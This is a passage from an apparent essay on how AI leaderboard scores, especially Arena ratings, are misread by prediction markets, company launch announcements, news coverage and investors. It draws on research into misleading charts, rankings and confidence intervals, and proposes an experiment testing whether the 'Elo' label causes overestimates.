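Emmerson and colleagues, who built the AI risk dashboard that uses the Artificial Analysis index, asked about understanding more directly in a survey. Twenty-one volunteers explored the dashboard freely and then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many chose 4 or 5 for five of these statements.

| What participants said they understood | Agreed, out of 21 |
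|---|---|
| Whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| What the score represents | 20 |
| How the capability weights are determined | 14 |
| The difference between a missing measurement and a poor result | 12 |
| What the score does not represent | 10 |

At least ten people were therefore confident about what the score represents but not about what it leaves out. It is hard to know what a score represents without knowing some of what it leaves out. Someone who thinks a safety score covers every danger from a model, for example, has misunderstood the score, however clear it seems to them.

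Emmerson and colleagues note that they measured only what participants said about their own understanding. Psychologists have good reason to distrust such reports. In studies from 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell after people had to write out how the devices work.

The dashboard would be easy to test in the same way. Under the heading "Systemic risk", it gives Anthropic 73.5 and the French company Mistral 17.9, and a higher number means less risk. A researcher could ask readers which company's models looked more dangerous, and what would happen to a model's score if the model became more capable but behaved just as safely. The score would fall, unless the user had set the weight on capability to zero. Readers could get both answers wrong even if they agreed with every statement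 in the survey.

### Betting on the "best AI"

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A price of 70 cents means, roughly, that traders give the event a 70% chance. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put trading in AI markets at around $20 million in August 2025. Operators need an exact rule to settle bets on which AI is best, and many use Arena's table.

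Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* sets the terms of one such contract, which pays out if the chosen model "is the top-ranked LLM model by Rank (UB)" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. Rank (UB), where UB stands for "upper bound", is the best rank in a model's rank spread, so several models can be first at once. Ties go to the model with the highest Arena score, then the most votes, then the earliest release date.

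The margins of error never affect who wins, even though Rank (UB) takes them into account. The model with the highest score always has a best possible rank of 1, because a rival's whole interval can lie above its own only if the rival's score is higher. If other models tie with it for first, the tie rule picks the one with the highest score. A lead of one point therefore pays as much as a lead of 100.

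An earlier contract treated ties differently. In Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a listing on the American trading app, a tie on Rank (UB) meant that every contract resolved to "No". Suppose two rival companies' models scored 1,507 ± 5 and 1,504 ± 11, and every other model was far behind. Under Kalshi's rule, the first model would be the "best AI" and its backers would collect, but under the 2025 rule no model's backers would. The 2025 rule's result is closer to what the votes support.

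Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* breaks any remaining tie alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI. The market needs a tie-breaking rule because it has to settle, and the rule can be arbitrary as long as nobody reads the outcome as a finding about AI.

#### What the titles assume

The titles of betting markets encourage readers to equate the top-ranked model with the best AI. In June 2026, Robinhood's market *Best AI this week* offered a bet on Claude at 97 cents. The small print defined the winner as the top-ranked model on Arena's leaderboard with style control removed. Arena's main table applies style control, so a visitor who checks it may see a different model in first place from the one that wins the bet.

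Readers who take the winner for the best AI must also assume that voters recognise the better answer. Jung and colleagues tested this on mathematical questions with a definite answer, using two AI models to mark the responses. When only one of the two responses was correct, voters picked it 74% of the time. Voters also preferred one response over the other in 79% of more than 1,000 comparisons where the prompt was just a greeting, such as "hi there".

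DeFi Rate, a betting guide, tells readers that their contract settles on a specified leaderboard result, "not on which model you prefer for coding, writing or research". This explains the score better than most news stories do. Bettors have a reason to care about the definition, since they lose money if they get it wrong.

Other contracts depend on the score itself. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* pays if any model on the text board reaches a set score by the end of 2026. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* priced Claude at 38 cents, ChatGPT at 11 and Gemini at 8. Both rely on the scale staying fixed, but Arena could trigger or prevent a payout by moving its anchor. The choice of table also matters, because the top model already scored exactly 1,550 in the mid-November version without ties.

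#### From a bet to a verdict

The trading doesn't show that bettors misunderstand the score. A bettor who thinks Arena is useless as a measure of ability can still make money by predicting which model its visitors will like. People tend to misread the score later, when someone reports the odds without the rule that settles the bets.

*AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reported that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model in October, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. It presented these figures as the market's judgment of each company's strength in developing AI, and never mentioned a leaderboard. If the October market used the same rule as Polymarket's year-end one, traders thought that OpenAI would not top Arena's table. They can't have thought it had almost no chance of leading by any measure, because its GPT-6 Astra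 had tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index a month earlier.

A Kalshi spokesperson makes a similar leap in PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, calling the company's markets "a source of truth on the likelihood of all events, including AI model progress". A market may well forecast a leaderboard accurately, but its forecast is only as informative about AI progress as the leaderboard itself.

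The definition also matters in contracts based on a different table. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes Kalshi contracts on which company will lead the "Coding Average" of LiveBench, a test whose questions are regularly rewritten, on 31 December 2026. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94. Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

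The traders and the panel could see the same scores. They disagreed about the future, including whether OpenAI would release another specialised coding model before the deadline. A company's odds can therefore fall on news of a rival's plans, and a price of 60 cents doesn't measure how good Anthropic's current model is.

Betting also gives people a motive to interfere with the votes. Under Kalshi's terms, a member can hold thousands of dollars in contracts on one model, so a few fake votes could be worth a lot when the top scores are close.

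### Launches and investors

Companies announcing a new model have an even stronger reason to make a lead sound large. In November 2025, xAI launched Grok 4.1, claiming that it led Arena's text board at 1,483 Elo, "a commanding margin of 31 points" over the best model from any other company. A 31-point lead means an expected score of 54%, so voters would choose the rival's answer 46 times in 100. The word "commanding" would be much harder to defend if xAI had described the lead that way.

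Google launched Gemini 3 a day later and announced "a breakthrough score of 1501 Elo". That was 18 points above xAI's figure, which gives Gemini 3 an expected score of 53% against xAI's model. Google's rank was real and worth announcing, but "breakthrough" sounds impressive in large part because the score passed 1,500, which is an arbitrary mark.

Investment coverage can present voters' preferences as a general verdict on which models are best. Contrary Research, which publishes analyses of technology companies for investors, writes that LMArena "helps answer the question of which AI models are best". In the next sentence, it explains that visitors vote for the response they think is stronger. This gives readers enough information to tell the two claims apart, but they have to notice the difference themselves. Policy reports have made related errors, as the AI Index did when it turned gaps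 between ratings into percentages.

None of this shows what readers concluded. A press release is good evidence of what a company wanted people to think, but readers may discount it. Several researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said they wait for others to try a new model before adopting it.

#### The GPT-5 chart

Sometimes the audience notices a misleading presentation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its livestream included a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 52.8%, but its bar was taller than the bar for the older o3 model, which scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the GPT-4o bar, though GPT-4o scored 30.8%.

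Viewers spotted the errors almost immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "mega chart screwup", and the company's written announcement had the correct chart. OpenAI need not have meant to deceive anyone. People could catch the errors because the numbers were printed on the bars. The distortion is harder to notice when a chart's axis starts above zero, because each bar ends at the right number even though the picture exaggerates the difference.

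### What experiments have found in other fields

Experiments suggest that shortening a graph's axis misleads most people. *Truncating bar graphs persistently misleads viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies in which people judged the size of differences in bar graphs, some with an axis starting at zero and others with a shortened axis starting above zero. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants judged the differences to be larger when the axis was shortened. The effect persisted after the researchers explained the problem, and even doctoral students in quantitative fields were susceptible.

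The usual advice to start a chart's axis at zero works for a percentage correct but not for Arena's ratings, because their zero is arbitrary. Suppose two models are rated 1,527 and 1,427. The first bar is nearly five times as long as the second if the axis starts at 1,400, but only 7% longer if it starts at zero. Neither chart shows that the first model should get 64 votes in 100 against the second, so charting expected scores would be clearer than charting the ratings as bars.

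Studies of hospital and college rankings suggest that a rank can influence people separately from the information it is based on. Pope (2009), in *Reacting to rankings*, studied the *U.S. News & World Report* hospital rankings using data on patients in Medicare, the American health programme for older people. The magazine also publishes the quality score from which it calculates the ranks, so Pope could separate the effect of the rank from that of the score. Hospitals that rose in the ranking attracted more patients even after Pope controlled for the quality score. For the average hospital, changes in rank shifted the number of non-emergency patients by about 5% from year to year.

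Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in quality disclosure*, found a similar effect for the magazine's college rankings. Rising one place brought a college about 1% more applications. But when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the underlying data had no such effect, although readers could have used it to work out the order. These were natural experiments, which relied on changes in how the magazine published its results and did not randomly assign readers to groups. They are still fairly strong evidence that the form of a ranking matters, because the information was available either way.

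People can misread margins of error too. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a graph until two averages were just significantly different. Many got it badly wrong, and ordinary readers of a leaderboard are unlikely to do better.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports that participants who saw only the uncertainty in an average overestimated the benefit of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than participants who saw how much individual results varied around the average. Arena's intervals likewise show only the uncertainty in each model's score. A model scoring 1,527 ± 3 should still lose more than a third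 of the votes against one scoring 1,427 ± 3, but the intervals are so far apart that a reader could easily conclude it nearly always wins.

### Has anyone tested the label itself?

The closest parallel to a change of label is an experiment on medical risks. In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk* (1993), Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two drugs for an imaginary disease. The drugs worked equally well, but they described one by its relative reduction in risk and the other by its absolute reduction. For example, cutting a risk from 10% to 8% is a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points. About 57% of the patients chose the drug with the relative figure, and 15% chose the other.

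None of these experiments used AI scores, and neither the interviews nor the survey about leaderboards compared different labels. The claim that names such as "Elo" cause misreadings therefore rests on analogy and on documented errors. The analogy is good for ranks and charts, since a leaderboard resembles a hospital ranking. It is weaker for the word "Elo", which may mean nothing to someone who has never played rated chess. The documented errors don't show that the name caused them, because a journalist could make the mistake of dividing one rating by another just as easily if the column were labelled "Arena score".

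Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by describing the same two models to four groups of people as "1,527 Elo and 1,427 Elo", "7% higher", "first and twentieth" or "a 64% chance of winning a vote". Each person would then predict how many of the next 100 voters would prefer the first model, and say how much more they would pay to use it. The correct prediction is 64, so the researchers could measure understanding without relying on how confident people felt. If the "Elo" group guessed 90 and another group, shown the same numbers labelled "Arena scores", guessed 65, the name would explain the overestimate. If both groups guessed 90, changing the name wouldn't help, and it would be better to print the expected share of votes beside the score.
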